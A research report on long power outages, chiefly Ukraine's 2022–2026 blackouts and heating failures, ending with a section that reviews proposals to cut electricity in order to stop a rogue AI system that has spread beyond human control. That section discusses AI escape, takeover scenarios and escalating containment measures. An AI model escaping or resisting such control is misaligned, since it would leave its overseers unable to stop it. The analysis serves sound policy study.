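In November 2022 the government launched its "Points of Invincibility", free public rooms and tents with heat, water, electricity, internet access and first-aid kits. The president announced that more than 4,000 were ready and would open around the clock if strikes cut the power for more than a few hours. By 17 December there were over 5,000, with about 10,000 more planned, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Cabinet Ministry* (2022). Opanasenko later reported 10,945 in *In Ukraine, almost 11 000 Points of Invincibility have become operational*. People could find them on a map in the government's mobile app, which worked offline if downloaded beforehand.

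Few people used the centres on an ordinary day. Ukrinform's *State Emergency Service opens 1,059 ‘points of invincibility’ across Ukraine* reported in late December that the emergency service's own centres had helped about 370,000 people since 18 November, but only a little over 4,000 in the previous day, or about four per centre. Ukrinform also reported that about 9 million people were without power that week. Even if all 5,000 centres had been equally busy, they would have served about 20,000 people a day, or one in 450 of those cut off. Most people evidently stayed at home or went to cafés with generators. The centres were mainly a backup for a total loss of supply, and they would need far more space in a deliberate shutdown.

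Phone service was harder to protect than hospitals because every mast needs its own battery or generator. Mobile networks were also overloaded whenever an outage cut off home internet. At the end of 2022 several districts of Kharkiv had no signal at all, and one resident drove to the fire station to report a burning flat. Officials who had handled long outages told REACH that keeping telecommunications working was urgent.

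The National Bank of Ukraine organised Power Banking, a network of more than 1,000 branches that banks agreed to keep open during blackouts so that cash and payments remained available. Razumkov Centre's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in September 2024* (2024) reports that all hospitals and more than 80% of schools had generators by that month. These figures count installed generators, but the health workers' survey from that summer suggests that about a fifth of staff could not always rely on them.

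### What it cost firms

Firms bought generators, cut other spending and earned less, according to *Ukraine's Energy Crisis* (2025), by UACAT analysts at the aid organisation Mercy Corps. In a small survey in July 2024, small and medium-sized businesses reported losing about 30% of their revenue. Hospitals moved operations to the hours when power was steadiest, which changed staff working hours. Farmers lost milk and meat when refrigeration failed.

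The economy still grew by about 3.5% in 2024, and steel output was higher than in either of the two previous years. Growth would probably have been faster with steady power. In April, after the first of that year's attacks, the central bank estimated the loss at 0.6% of GDP growth. The economy therefore kept working under severe rationing, although the country was also receiving a great deal of foreign aid.

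### Fuel and money from abroad

Russian attacks put Ukraine's main oil refinery out of action in spring 2022, so nearly all the petrol and diesel for generators came from abroad. The UN mission heard that some medical facilities used 700 litres a day. If all 643 hospitals that had received generators from the health ministry used that much, they would need about 450,000 litres a day, enough to fill 15 large tanker lorries. If the 470,000 generators that Ukrainians imported in late 2022 were all small petrol models running six hours a day, they would use about 5.4 million litres a day, about 12 times as much as the hospitals. A government short of fuel could keep its hospitals running through a long shutdown, but only if it stopped private buyers from emptying the depots.

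Foreign donors supplied equipment as well as money. In December 2022, the US aid agency USAID gave the city of Mykolaiv 15 generators for critical sites. Donors also paid for much of the emergency water supply. When the United States suspended its aid in January 2025, deliveries of bottled water and repairs to wells and pipes stopped or slowed, and water utilities expected 20% less assistance.

Ukrainians themselves borrowed to pay for much of the backup power. In the nine months to March 2025, the country's banks lent 14.1 billion hryvnias (about $340 million) for energy projects, according to DiXi Group's *Russian war against Ukraine* (2025). Most of it went on cogeneration units, solar plants and generators with a combined capacity of 505 megawatts. In January and February 2025, Ukraine imported generating sets worth $345 million, eight times as much as a year earlier. It could import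 them because factories, ports and refineries in neighbouring countries still had electricity.

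## Ukraine, 2025–2026: when heating failed as well as power

In earlier winters of the war, most Ukrainian cities away from the front lost electricity for hours at a time but kept their district heating. From October 2025 Russia attacked power plants and substations almost continuously, and for the first time it made large-scale attacks on the plants that heat cities. Kyiv suffered most. In early February 2026 it had so little electricity that rationing was close to a total loss of supply.

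### What the strikes destroyed

The strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity over the winter, more than half of what Ukraine had when the winter began, according to OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026). They hit almost every power plant except the nuclear ones. National generation fell to 11 gigawatts in January, ReliefWeb (2026) reported.

The UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026) documents at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and at least 74 on heating plants and other heating infrastructure between October 2025 and March 2026. Ukrainian counts are much higher. Life in War's *This brought us even closer together* (2026) reports more than 4,500 attacks on the energy system in 2025. The Ukrainian figures probably include every small drone strike near the front, so the capacity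 lost measures the damage better than the number of attacks. Ukraine also attacked a power plant in Russia's Belgorod region, causing temporary power and heating outages there.

The winter of 2025–2026 was Ukraine's coldest since 2010, with temperatures below −20°C, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). The cold raised demand for electricity while the strikes reduced supply.

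### Electricity and fuel from abroad

Imports covered about 20% of Ukraine's electricity consumption that winter. Monthly imports tripled from 415,000 megawatt-hours in November to 1.26 million in February. February's imports averaged 1.9 gigawatts, about three-quarters of what the cross-border lines can carry.

Hungary supplied almost half of Ukraine's electricity imports in February, and Slovakia supplied 18%. Both governments threatened to stop exports unless Ukraine restored the flow of Russian oil through a pipeline that Russian shelling had interrupted. Neither stopped them, although Slovakia ended an agreement on emergency supplies.

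Ukraine also imported nearly a million tonnes of petrol and diesel a month in December and January, about 300,000 tonnes more than the monthly average for 2025. OSW thinks generators were the main reason. If all the extra fuel went into generators that burned 0.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, they would have produced about a million megawatt-hours a month, nearly as much electricity as Ukraine imported in February. That is an upper limit, since traders may have stored some of the fuel.

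### Two hours of power a day

The UN Human Rights Office said in January that scheduled outages routinely lasted up to 18 hours a day. On 7 February, after another large attack, Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) said that Kyiv's residents were getting power for only one and a half to two hours a day.

Two hours of power a day is far too little to keep hot water moving through a building's radiators, and households with electric cookers have to do all their cooking in that time. Svitlana, a Kyiv pensioner, told Amnesty International researchers that she cooked at night if that was when the power came on (*Mine is half-trouble only*, 2026).

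Some people had no power at all for days. A man in Dnipro said his house had none for almost seven days in early January. Euhenia, a journalist in Odesa, went about three days without it in December and thought nearby buildings had been off for five to seven. These individual accounts can't show how many people had outages that long, but they describe complete outages in large cities some way from the front.

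The grid also became less stable. On 31 January failures spread across seven regions and into Moldova. Smaller faults in cities, districts and single buildings continued after the weather improved, partly because repeatedly switching equipment on and off wears it out.

### Why Kyiv could not bring in heat from elsewhere

Kyiv gets much of its heat from large cogeneration plants, so a strike on one cuts off both heat and electricity. Operators can replace some of the electricity with supply from another region or from Hungary, but hot water would cool over that distance, so each district depends on the plants it has pipes to.

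At times about 6,000 of Kyiv's roughly 11,000 apartment blocks had no heat, which affected about 2 million people. The table shows how the number changed during and after one failure. The first figure comes from the city's mayor, as reported by UN News, and the next two come from Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026). The last comes from *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter are exposing Ukraine’s civilians* (2026), a statement by the UN monitoring mission (HRMMU).

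| Date in 2026 | Kyiv apartment blocks without heat |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January, morning | 5,635 |
| 20 January, evening | over 4,000 |
| 22 January, morning | about 3,000 |
| February to the end of winter | at least 1,100 |

Crews reconnected almost half of the 5,635 buildings in two days. Nearly 80% of the 5,635 had only recently got their heat back after earlier strikes that month, so crews were repeating much of the work.

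The 1,100 blocks in the last row depended on the Darnytska plant, which Russian strikes destroyed in early February. If they were of average size, about 370,000 people lived in them. Strikes also seriously damaged the city's two other large heat and power plants.

The loss of heating also worsens the electricity shortage. If the 2 million people affected lived in 800,000 flats and each household plugged in one 1.5-kilowatt heater, the heaters would together draw 1.2 gigawatts, about a tenth of what Ukraine was generating in January. Most of them would start as soon as the power came back, when a local network is already prone to overload.

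### How drained and refilled pipes burst

A heating failure can damage a building long after the strike that caused it.

1. The heating plant stops, or a power cut stops the pumps, and the water in the building's pipes and radiators begins to cool.
2. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, which can split a metal pipe. Workers therefore drain the building before that happens.
3. When the heat returns, workers refill the system with hot water. OSW reports that old pipes frequently burst at this stage, probably because corroded metal and joints can't take the sudden change in heat and pressure.
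4. Water floods the flats along a whole riser, the vertical pipe that serves one flat above another. Those flats stay cold until someone has repaired the pipe and filled it again, even though the heating plant is running.

In some buildings, the pipes froze before anyone drained them. The head of one homeowners' association in Kyiv told Amnesty International that switchboards had also burned out. *On the Brink of Utility Disaster* (Okunev, 2026) includes a photograph of a flooded flat in the central Pechersk district.

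Broken pipes are an exception to the rule that a deliberate shutdown destroys no equipment. If a government cut the power in hard frost and let the heating stop, thousands of buildings might have broken pipes when it switched the grid back on. It could avoid this by treating heating plants and their pumps as critical loads, or by sending plumbers to drain the pipes in every building beforehand.

### How fast a flat cools

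A simple formula shows how much the weather matters. If nothing heats a flat, then:

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + (starting difference × e^(−hours ÷ time constant))

The starting difference is the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature when the heating stops. The time constant measures how slowly the building loses heat. The table assumes a time constant of 60 hours, which is plausible for a concrete-panel block, and a starting indoor temperature of 20°C.

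| Outdoor temperature | Hours to reach 18°C | Hours to reach 12°C | Hours to reach 9°C | Hours to reach 0°C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10°C | 13 | 97 | never | never |
| 0°C | 6 | 31 | 48 | never |
| −10°C | 4 | 19 | 27 | 66 |
| −20°C | 3 | 13 | 19 | 42 |

The World Health Organization recommends indoor temperatures of at least 18°C. Michele Heisler, medical director of Physicians for Human Rights, says that people, especially older people, are at real risk of hypothermia below 9°C.

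Actual flats usually stayed warmer than the table implies, because people, gas stoves and neighbouring flats gave off some heat and most buildings got some heating between failures. Nadiia, a mother in Kyiv, measured 12.5°C in her 14th-floor flat in the second week of severe power cuts. A better-insulated building would have a longer time constant, which would raise every number in the table by the same proportion, but a flat would still reach 9°C two and a half times as fast at −20°C as at 0°C.

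Cold therefore shortens the time a city can go without power. In mild weather, the city first runs short of water, food and generator fuel, which a government can deliver. In hard frost, unheated flats can become dangerous within a day or two, and pipes may start to freeze before the end of the third day.

### How people kept warm

Gas made a great difference. Families with gas hobs left them burning for hours. Some built small brick arches over the flames, heated pots on top and carried them into other rooms. Some DIY shops ran out of bricks. Euhenia, who had a gas stove, could not imagine how people managed in the all-electric twelve-storey blocks next to hers.

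Other people slept fully dressed with bottles of hot water. Some put up camping tents on their beds and lit candles inside, despite the risk of fire. A doctor in Kyiv considered moving to a village house with a wood or coal stove, but rents for such houses and fuel prices had soared.

The government again ran warming centres, this time in large tents. One woman told Amnesty International that she spent about three hours a day in one. People on upper floors who needed a lift could not reach the centres.

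Hospitals suspended some procedures and rescheduled surgery. Many schools closed, and one mother, Nadiia, said her son's classroom was 11 to 12°C. UNICEF reported that power and heating outages disrupted an estimated 66% of learning time between mid-January and mid-February.

### Kyiv's official count of zero deaths

On 6 March the Kyiv city administration said it had no record of anyone dying from cold caused by the outages. Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026) describes rumours that cold homes had killed two people that winter, Pavlo Loiko, 82, and a woman of 88. Officials said forensic examinations had found chronic cardiovascular disease in both. The city recorded some deaths from hypothermia, but said they had happened outdoors, mostly among homeless people.

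Both the rumours and the official finding could be right. Cold narrows the blood vessels, raises blood pressure and makes blood more likely to clot, so it can bring on a heart attack or stroke in someone who already has heart disease, and the doctor then records the heart disease as the cause of death. Heisler said that the risk of death peaks five or six days after severe exposure to cold and can last about 23 days. Someone whose heating failed on 9 January could therefore die as a result at the end of the month, after their flat was warm again.

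A count of zero is not credible for a city where about 2 million people lost their heating, some for weeks. Kyiv's figure shows only that nobody certified a death as caused by an outage. Puerto Rico's first official count was also based on certified causes of death, and the true toll was probably more than 40 times higher. A volunteer who visited older residents in freezing flats told the newspaper they believed some people could have died from the cold. Amnesty International feared the same for people cut off from any help.

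Al Jazeera's *In Ukraine, deaths from hypothermia rise as Russia attacks energy system* reports at least ten hypothermia deaths in Ternopil and Rivne, two western regions with about 5% of Ukraine's pre-war population. The same rate across the country would mean about 200 deaths. But this figure does not show how many deaths the outages caused, because these regions had much less damage than Kyiv and people die of hypothermia in any cold winter.

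No researcher appears to have published an estimate of excess deaths for that winter, and one would be hard to make. In a city of 3 million with 12 deaths per 1,000 people a year, about 3,000 people would die in an ordinary month. The mayor said 600,000 residents left in January. If they were of average age and health, the expected number of deaths would fall by 600, so the outages could have killed 600 people in a month without raising the total. A researcher would also have to separate the effect of cold flats from that of a cold winter, which brings more deaths even where the heating works.

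### How many people left home

The mayor's estimate of 600,000 departures is about a fifth of Kyiv's population. A survey suggests that a smaller share of people moved in the country as a whole. In late January the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), a polling organisation, asked 1,003 adults whether they had moved because of problems with power or heating, and 9% said they had. Two-thirds of those had gone to another town or village, most of the rest had moved within the same town or village, and 3% had gone abroad (Babel, 2026).

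Most had already returned, and under 3% of all respondents were still away, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians against giving up territories for security guarantees* (2026). Gradus' *Most Ukrainians are staying home despite blackouts* (2026) found that 87% of its respondents had not moved. Neither survey rules out a large exodus from Kyiv, where the outages were worse than elsewhere. KIIS did not interview people who had left the country since the invasion.

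### Did the outages weaken people's will to go on?

KIIS regularly asks Ukrainians how long they are willing to endure the war. The table gives the share who answered "as long as necessary".

| Survey | Share |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 62% |
| 23–29 January 2026 | 65% |
| Mid-February 2026 | 52% |
| 1–8 March 2026 | 54% |
| 20–27 April 2026 | 48% |
| 20 July–3 August 2026 | 61% |
| October 2026 | 63% |
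| 21 November–2 December 2026 | 55% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a change of less than about 6 points between two surveys may be chance. The fall from January to February and the recovery by August are too large to be chance.

The timing suggests that outages were not the main cause. Support was highest in late January, during the worst power cuts, and it was higher in Kyiv (72%) than in any other region. Only 5% of all adults were unwilling to endure the war as long as necessary and gave power or heating problems as a reason (Pohorilov, 2026, *Fewer Ukrainians now believe war will end in first half of 2026*). A KIIS expert quoted in ArmyInform's *Ready for further resistance* (2026) saw no increase in support for peace on any terms, even in Kyiv.

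The low point was April, when NV's *Almost half of Ukrainians expect war to end no earlier than 2027* (2026) reported 48%. By then the electricity supply had improved considerably, and since mid-March there had been some days with no restrictions on household use.

*Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war* (Hrychyshkina and Balachuk, 2026) reports that KIIS attributed the drop in February partly to the lack of progress in peace talks. *Fewer Ukrainians ready to endure war as long as needed, survey shows* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports that willingness to endure the war fell from 58% in January to 35% in March among people who would reluctantly give up the Donbas region in exchange for security guarantees, but only from 74% to 67% among firm opponents of such a deal. These figures support KIIS's explanation, since people who had hoped for a settlement had more reason to be disappointed.

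KIIS also cited the weak Western reaction to the strikes, the US and Israeli attack on Iran and the usual low mood of February. It thought the hard winter had contributed too, because some people relaxed after months of strain. The outages may therefore have had a delayed effect, but the polls can't separate it from the other causes. By summer the share of Ukrainians willing to endure the war had recovered to 61% (Aris, 2026, *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*).

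In an October KIIS poll, 76% of respondents said they would want Ukraine to continue armed resistance even if Russian strikes left part of the population without power, heat and working sewers for periods of the winter, while 15% would give in to Russia's demands (Berger, 2026, in *Ukrainernes motstandsvilje holder seg høy*, a Norwegian summary).

In the latest survey, the share willing to endure the war as long as necessary fell to 55%, and this time KIIS named the cold and the power cuts among the probable causes of growing uncertainty, according to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026). In Kyiv the share fell from 76% to 63%, but this could be chance, because the national sample of 1,026 people probably included only about 100 from the city. The rise in undecided answers there, from 7% to 22%, is less likely to be chance. Nationally, 32% of respondents said life was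 hard but bearable, and only 9% called their situation unbearable, according to another news report on the survey (*Готовность украинцев терпеть войну*).

### How far to trust the polls

People may give a pollster the patriotic answer. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* cites an experiment in which KIIS asked respondents what an acquaintance thought of President Zelensky, rather than what they thought themselves. Reported trust in him was 53% with this wording, compared with 61% when people were asked directly. If the question about enduring the war had a similar bias, the true figure for January would be about 57% instead of 65%, still a majority. Re: Russia also judges that the bias is probably not very large.

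The polls miss soldiers at the front, refugees abroad and many people close to the fighting. They may also miss people with the worst outages, because KIIS interviews by mobile phone and these people may be unable to charge theirs. Changes between surveys are more reliable than the levels, because most of these gaps recur in each survey.

### Whom people blamed

KIIS asked about the main cause of the outages in late November and December 2025. UNN's *Most Ukrainians named Russian strikes as the cause of power outages* reports that 57% named Russian strikes, 29% said the Ukrainian authorities had prepared too little, and 8% blamed a lack of Western support.

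The Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian research institute, asked a similar question around the start of February 2026 and appears to have allowed several answers. The results are in Interfax-Ukraine's *Three-quarters of Ukrainians have problems with electricity and heating and blame Russia* (2026).

| Who was responsible | December 2022 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian forces | not reported | 78.7% |
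| Local authorities | 13.6% | 46.5% |
| Utility companies | 17.7% | 20.5% |
| President and government | 12.7% | 17.4% |
| Western countries | 25% | 4.3% |

Blame for local authorities more than tripled. City governments are responsible for much of the heating and water supply, and these had failed in far more places than in 2022, which may explain most of the increase. Although Russian missiles were the obvious cause, nearly half the country held its own officials partly responsible. A government that cut off the power itself could expect much more of the blame.

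### The campaign of autumn 2026

In spring 2026 the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, planned to repair 4 gigawatts of generating capacity before the next winter and to build another 1.5 gigawatts in small plants. That would have replaced about 60% of the 9 gigawatts lost or damaged. The UN Human Rights Office warned in June that a full repair by winter was impossible.

Ukraine was also short of air defence ammunition. Only Patriot systems could stop Russian ballistic missiles, and OSW reports that the war in Iran used up more Patriot interceptors in two weeks than manufacturers make in a year.

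Russia resumed mass attacks at the end of the summer. In the largest of the year, on 3 November, it aimed 289 drones and 76 missiles at energy sites in ten regions. The attack stopped three thermal plants, and three drones targeted a substation that the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant needs for stable operation (Culverwell, 2026, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant*). Many people had already begun to leave Kyiv, though nobody seems to have published a count.

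Russia may have chosen these targets as part of a wider plan. h.ua's *Понад 40 російських ударів по енергетиці за три дні зими* (2026) reports that in early November the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described an intercepted Russian plan to disconnect Ukraine's nuclear plants from the grid and cut Kyiv off from outside power. With so many thermal plants out of action, losing the nuclear plants would leave the country with little electricity besides imports.

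Repairs became slower and more dangerous. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*, reports that new strikes were damaging equipment before crews had finished fixing it. Shmyhal said that Russia was deliberately attacking the repair crews. Crews still restored power to nearly 15 million customers in November. That figure presumably counts customers again each time they were reconnected, so it reflects repeated outages as well as the number of people affected.

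Russia struck energy sites more than 40 times in the first three days of December. Vivdych's *Fix it, get hit again* (2026) reports that the grid operator had extended round-the-clock outage schedules to most regions by 4 December. Two days later, another strike left parts of Kyiv without electricity and heat, according to NV's *Zelenskyy warns Russia is preparing new strikes to plunge Ukraine into blackout* (2026).

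## Proposals since 2025 to cut power on purpose to stop an AI system

Since 2025 several researchers have discussed cutting electricity to stop an AI system that is out of human control. They treat a large power cut as a last resort, and most of their detailed proposals concern narrower measures. They write more about when to order a blackout than about how a country would live through it and restart its grid.

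### Why anyone would choose a blackout

An AI model is software, so it can run on any suitable computer that holds a copy. If all the copies are on one company's machines, its staff can turn those machines off. A blackout is worth discussing only if the system is running on many machines outside anyone's control and narrower measures have failed.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists cutting off parts of the electrical grid among the last resorts that need more research, along with electromagnetic pulse (EMP) weapons and cyber weapons. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider an AI system fairly simple to shut down while it is confined to data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut it down if it had spread widely to personal computers.

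Power is an obvious target because every computer needs it, whoever owns it, but water pumps and ventilators need power too. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), therefore puts disconnection from the grid last of six escalating responses, as the most damaging and least precise. The first five are monitoring, withdrawing the system's access to accounts and networks, having the developer shut down the model, having the operator shut down the data centre, and forcing network companies to disconnect it.

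Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power cut in a mid-level emergency, where a moderately dangerous AI system is running on known hardware and its developer can't switch it off. That would mean cutting power to one or a few sites rather than a whole country.

### Vermeer's options for a worldwide emergency

Some ways of stopping an AI system that had spread around the world would do more damage than a power cut. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue system or remove it. Vermeer assumed a threat grave enough to justify heavy collateral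 damage, but found none of the three likely to be reliable.

A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. The slower part of the pulse could wreck transmission equipment, and the country might then wait years for replacement transformers. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer's test is that a pulse must damage the AI system's ability to threaten people more than it damages people's ability to respond.

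An internet shutdown would leave the transformers intact, but industrial controls, finance, public safety and traffic control all use the network. Vermeer expected massive economic harm and significant harm to people if society had not prepared. The shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would still have to coordinate its removal without the internet. A blackout would make that even harder, because telephones would soon fail too.

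Vermeer left cutting power to data centres out of the assessment because it is a local measure. But Vermeer thought that officials who could identify specific targets might prefer cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region to using a pulse. Vermeer gave no estimate of deaths or costs for any option, so the comparison rests on judgment.

### What players chose in RAND's exercises

RAND also simulated such a crisis in four two-hour exercises, the first in spring 2025, in which 50 people played the US president's senior national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

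In the story, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own, carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and protect essential services from further attack. They asked how to turn off only particular systems and which infrastructure to take offline first, and they thought the US government was poorly equipped for this. Players listed isolating suspect data centres among the steps worth taking no matter who was behind the attack. Their ideas for striking back at the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using EMP weapons, but Smith and colleagues do not record any group choosing a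 national power cut.

The players expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects, but they didn't know how large the effects would be and asked for more analysis. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. All four groups thought they would need to cooperate with China, and they wanted a private channel for this set up before any crisis.

These exercises are weak evidence of what a real government would do, because the players had nothing at stake and RAND had prepared the courses of action they discussed. Still, the players mostly asked for precise measures, even though they were free to recommend drastic ones.

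### Gruetzemacher's three classes of response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response, sorted by how much essential infrastructure they disrupt, and places a national power shutdown in one of them. Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, had reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND.

| Class | Measures against a hostile AI system | Likely harm from the measures |
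| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, shutting down one data centre at most | Local |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, disrupting networks, disabling robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Loss of medical care, food and water, perhaps for billions of people |

Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for cases in which humanity is about to lose control of its future. It would require approval at the highest political level and very high confidence that the threat is real. Automatic triggers, which suit smaller accidents, are generally a poor choice for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm. But Gruetzemacher concedes that in a fast emergency, officials might have to decide before they can reach high confidence.

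### Weighing the harm averted against the harm done

Gruetzemacher's rule is that the threshold for each class should be roughly equal to the damage that the response itself would do. Taken literally, this could mean waiting until the AI system had already done as much harm as a blackout. Only future harm matters to the decision, however, and officials would have to guess how large it would be. A more complete rule would be to order the shutdown if:

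chance the threat is real × chance the shutdown stops it × harm the threat would do > harm the shutdown would do

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the threat is real and a 50% chance that a shutdown would stop it. To justify the shutdown, the harm they fear would have to be more than ten times the harm the shutdown would do. A threat to all of humanity would easily meet that condition. A system that steals money or disrupts a few hospitals would do far too little harm to justify a national blackout.

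Preparation reduces the harm of a shutdown, and Gruetzemacher argues that this would make leaders more willing to order one when needed. The priorities are food, medicines and a more robust power system. Gruetzemacher adds that gas supplies could be especially vulnerable in cold countries in midwinter. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on their work. Preparation should also be politically easier than slowing AI development, and much of it would be useful in other disasters.

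If preparation halved the harm of a shutdown, a threat half as likely would justify one, so governments would order more shutdowns on false alarms. Accepting this drawback may be reasonable if the preparations work, but it would be a serious mistake if leaders overestimated them. In Venezuela, for example, many hospital generators turned out not to work.

### The case for keeping a shutdown as a last resort

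Supporters can argue that people recover from blackouts but might never recover from losing control to an AI system. Puerto Rico, Venezuela and Ukraine all had weeks of severe outages and many deaths, but their societies kept going. If humanity's survival were at stake, even a much deadlier blackout could be the lesser harm.

The other ways to stop an AI system that has spread to ordinary computers are also poor. EMP weapons would wreck equipment and could start a nuclear war, and the AI tools Vermeer describes are speculative. Grid operators already have the switches and procedures for cutting power. They could begin in one region and, if the alarm proved false, reconnect it within hours or days.

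Gruetzemacher thinks that a credible threat of containment could deter an AI system from trying to take control, even if no one ordered a shutdown. This assumes that the system would weigh risks much as a human adversary does, so deterrence is a weak basis for policy.

### The case that no leader would order or sustain one

A leader would have to accept nearly certain deaths to prevent uncertain ones, on technical advice that few people could check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the usual argument for switching an AI system off assumes that this would not create a greater hazard. A long national blackout could easily create one. It would also deprive people of the telephones, computers and laboratories they would need to find and remove the AI system, which was one of Vermeer's objections to EMP weapons.

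Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a major incident would cross borders and that no country could manage it alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. The framework does not cover how countries would coordinate. A country that blacked itself out alone would suffer all the harm of the blackout but get only part of the benefit, so each government would have a reason to wait for others to act first.

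Keeping the power off may be harder than cutting it. Gruetzemacher wants the measures to stay in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone, since lifting them early could bring the original danger back. Suppose a government announces a 30-day shutdown. By day 20, most of the harm has already happened, and ten more days may seem worthwhile. But if the experts then ask for another 30 days, the harm still to come is at least as large as it was at the start, and the public has less reason to believe the new date. A leader might have to make this decision several times.

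These objections seem decisive against cutting all power to a whole country with no set end, except perhaps in the most extreme emergency. They are much weaker against a cut of a day or two in one region.

### How a chosen shutdown differs from the three cases

A deliberate shutdown would have advantages over the outages in Puerto Rico, Venezuela and Ukraine, but some of those advantages depend on having time to prepare.

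| | The three cases | A chosen shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | Damaged by wind, neglect, failed restarts or missiles | Intact at the start |
| Notice | Days at most, often none | Days or weeks, if the threat allows |
| Season | Outside the government's control | Mild weather, if the threat can wait |
| Critical loads | Often dependent on generators | Still on the grid where the wiring allows |
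| Outside help | Substantial, except in Venezuela | Little if many countries act together |
| End date | When crews had restored enough power | When officials judge that the threat is gone |
| Blame | Shared with a storm or an enemy, except in Venezuela | Mostly on the government |

Advance warning and a choice of season are the least dependable advantages of a deliberate shutdown. With a few weeks' warning, a government could fill fuel tanks, move patients and deliver water. It could also avoid freezing flats and burst pipes by cutting power in May rather than January. But if an emergency can wait until May, it might not be serious enough to justify a blackout.

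Keeping critical loads on the grid is worth more, because hospitals and waterworks would not have to rely on generators, and some power plants and lines would keep running. Operators could then rebuild supply from a working part of the grid, without a full black start. However, hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges are full of computers, which staff would have to check or work without.

If the whole grid had gone down, restarting it could be harder than after an ordinary blackout. A badly managed restart could break equipment, as apparently happened in Venezuela. Operators would also have to make sure that the grid's control computers were safe to use. Gruetzemacher suggests requiring two people to authorise the restart of any large power plant or network in person. This seems sensible, but it would add a step at every site.

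Puerto Rico and Ukraine both relied on help from places that still had power. If a dozen neighbouring countries shut down together, they could do little for one another, and outside help could disappear altogether. Staggering the shutdowns would preserve some help but might fail to stop the AI system.

The uncertain end date is probably the worst disadvantage, but there may be a partial remedy. Gruetzemacher suggests that officials might be able to restore power and still contain the AI system if networks, including people's own devices, stayed disconnected. Pumps, refrigerators, heating and lifts could then work again, but card payments, deliveries and most communications would still suffer. Grid operators would also need separate links between their control rooms and plants. The blackout would have to last only until officials had disconnected the networks, which might be long before they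 could prove the threat was gone.

The government would also struggle to show that it had been right. If the shutdown worked, the disaster would not happen, and many people would conclude that there had never been a threat. Even in Ukraine, many people partly blamed their own officials for outages that Russian missiles had caused.

### Data centres can outlast the homes around them

A general power cut would leave homes without electricity at once, while many data centres would switch to batteries and diesel generators. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* cites a report by Virginia's environment agency that a substation fire in Loudoun County left data centres on backup power for several days in summer 2025.

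US officials already use these generators. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on them so that homes would have more grid power for air-conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order lets a power distributor move large customers onto backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). In both cases the data centres leave the grid but their computers keep running.

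Some new AI data centers will barely need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with an announced capacity of 10.6 gigawatts. That is almost as much as Ukraine was generating in January 2026, though companies may not build all of it.

A government that blacked out a region to stop its data centres could therefore harm households for days before the computers stopped. It would still have to get someone to turn off the generators or stop their fuel deliveries, and if it could do that, it would have little need for the blackout. Cutting power to everyone makes more sense against a system running on home and office computers, most of which would stop within hours.

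### Cutting off only the data centres

In February 2025, about 40 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power at the same time when a high-voltage line malfunctioned. They had been using more electricity than a million homes, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand*. Cutting off 40 such sites for 30 days would mean 28,800 customer-hours lost. Cutting off a million homes for 30 days would reduce electricity use by about the same amount, but 720 million customer-hours would be lost, 25,000 times as many.

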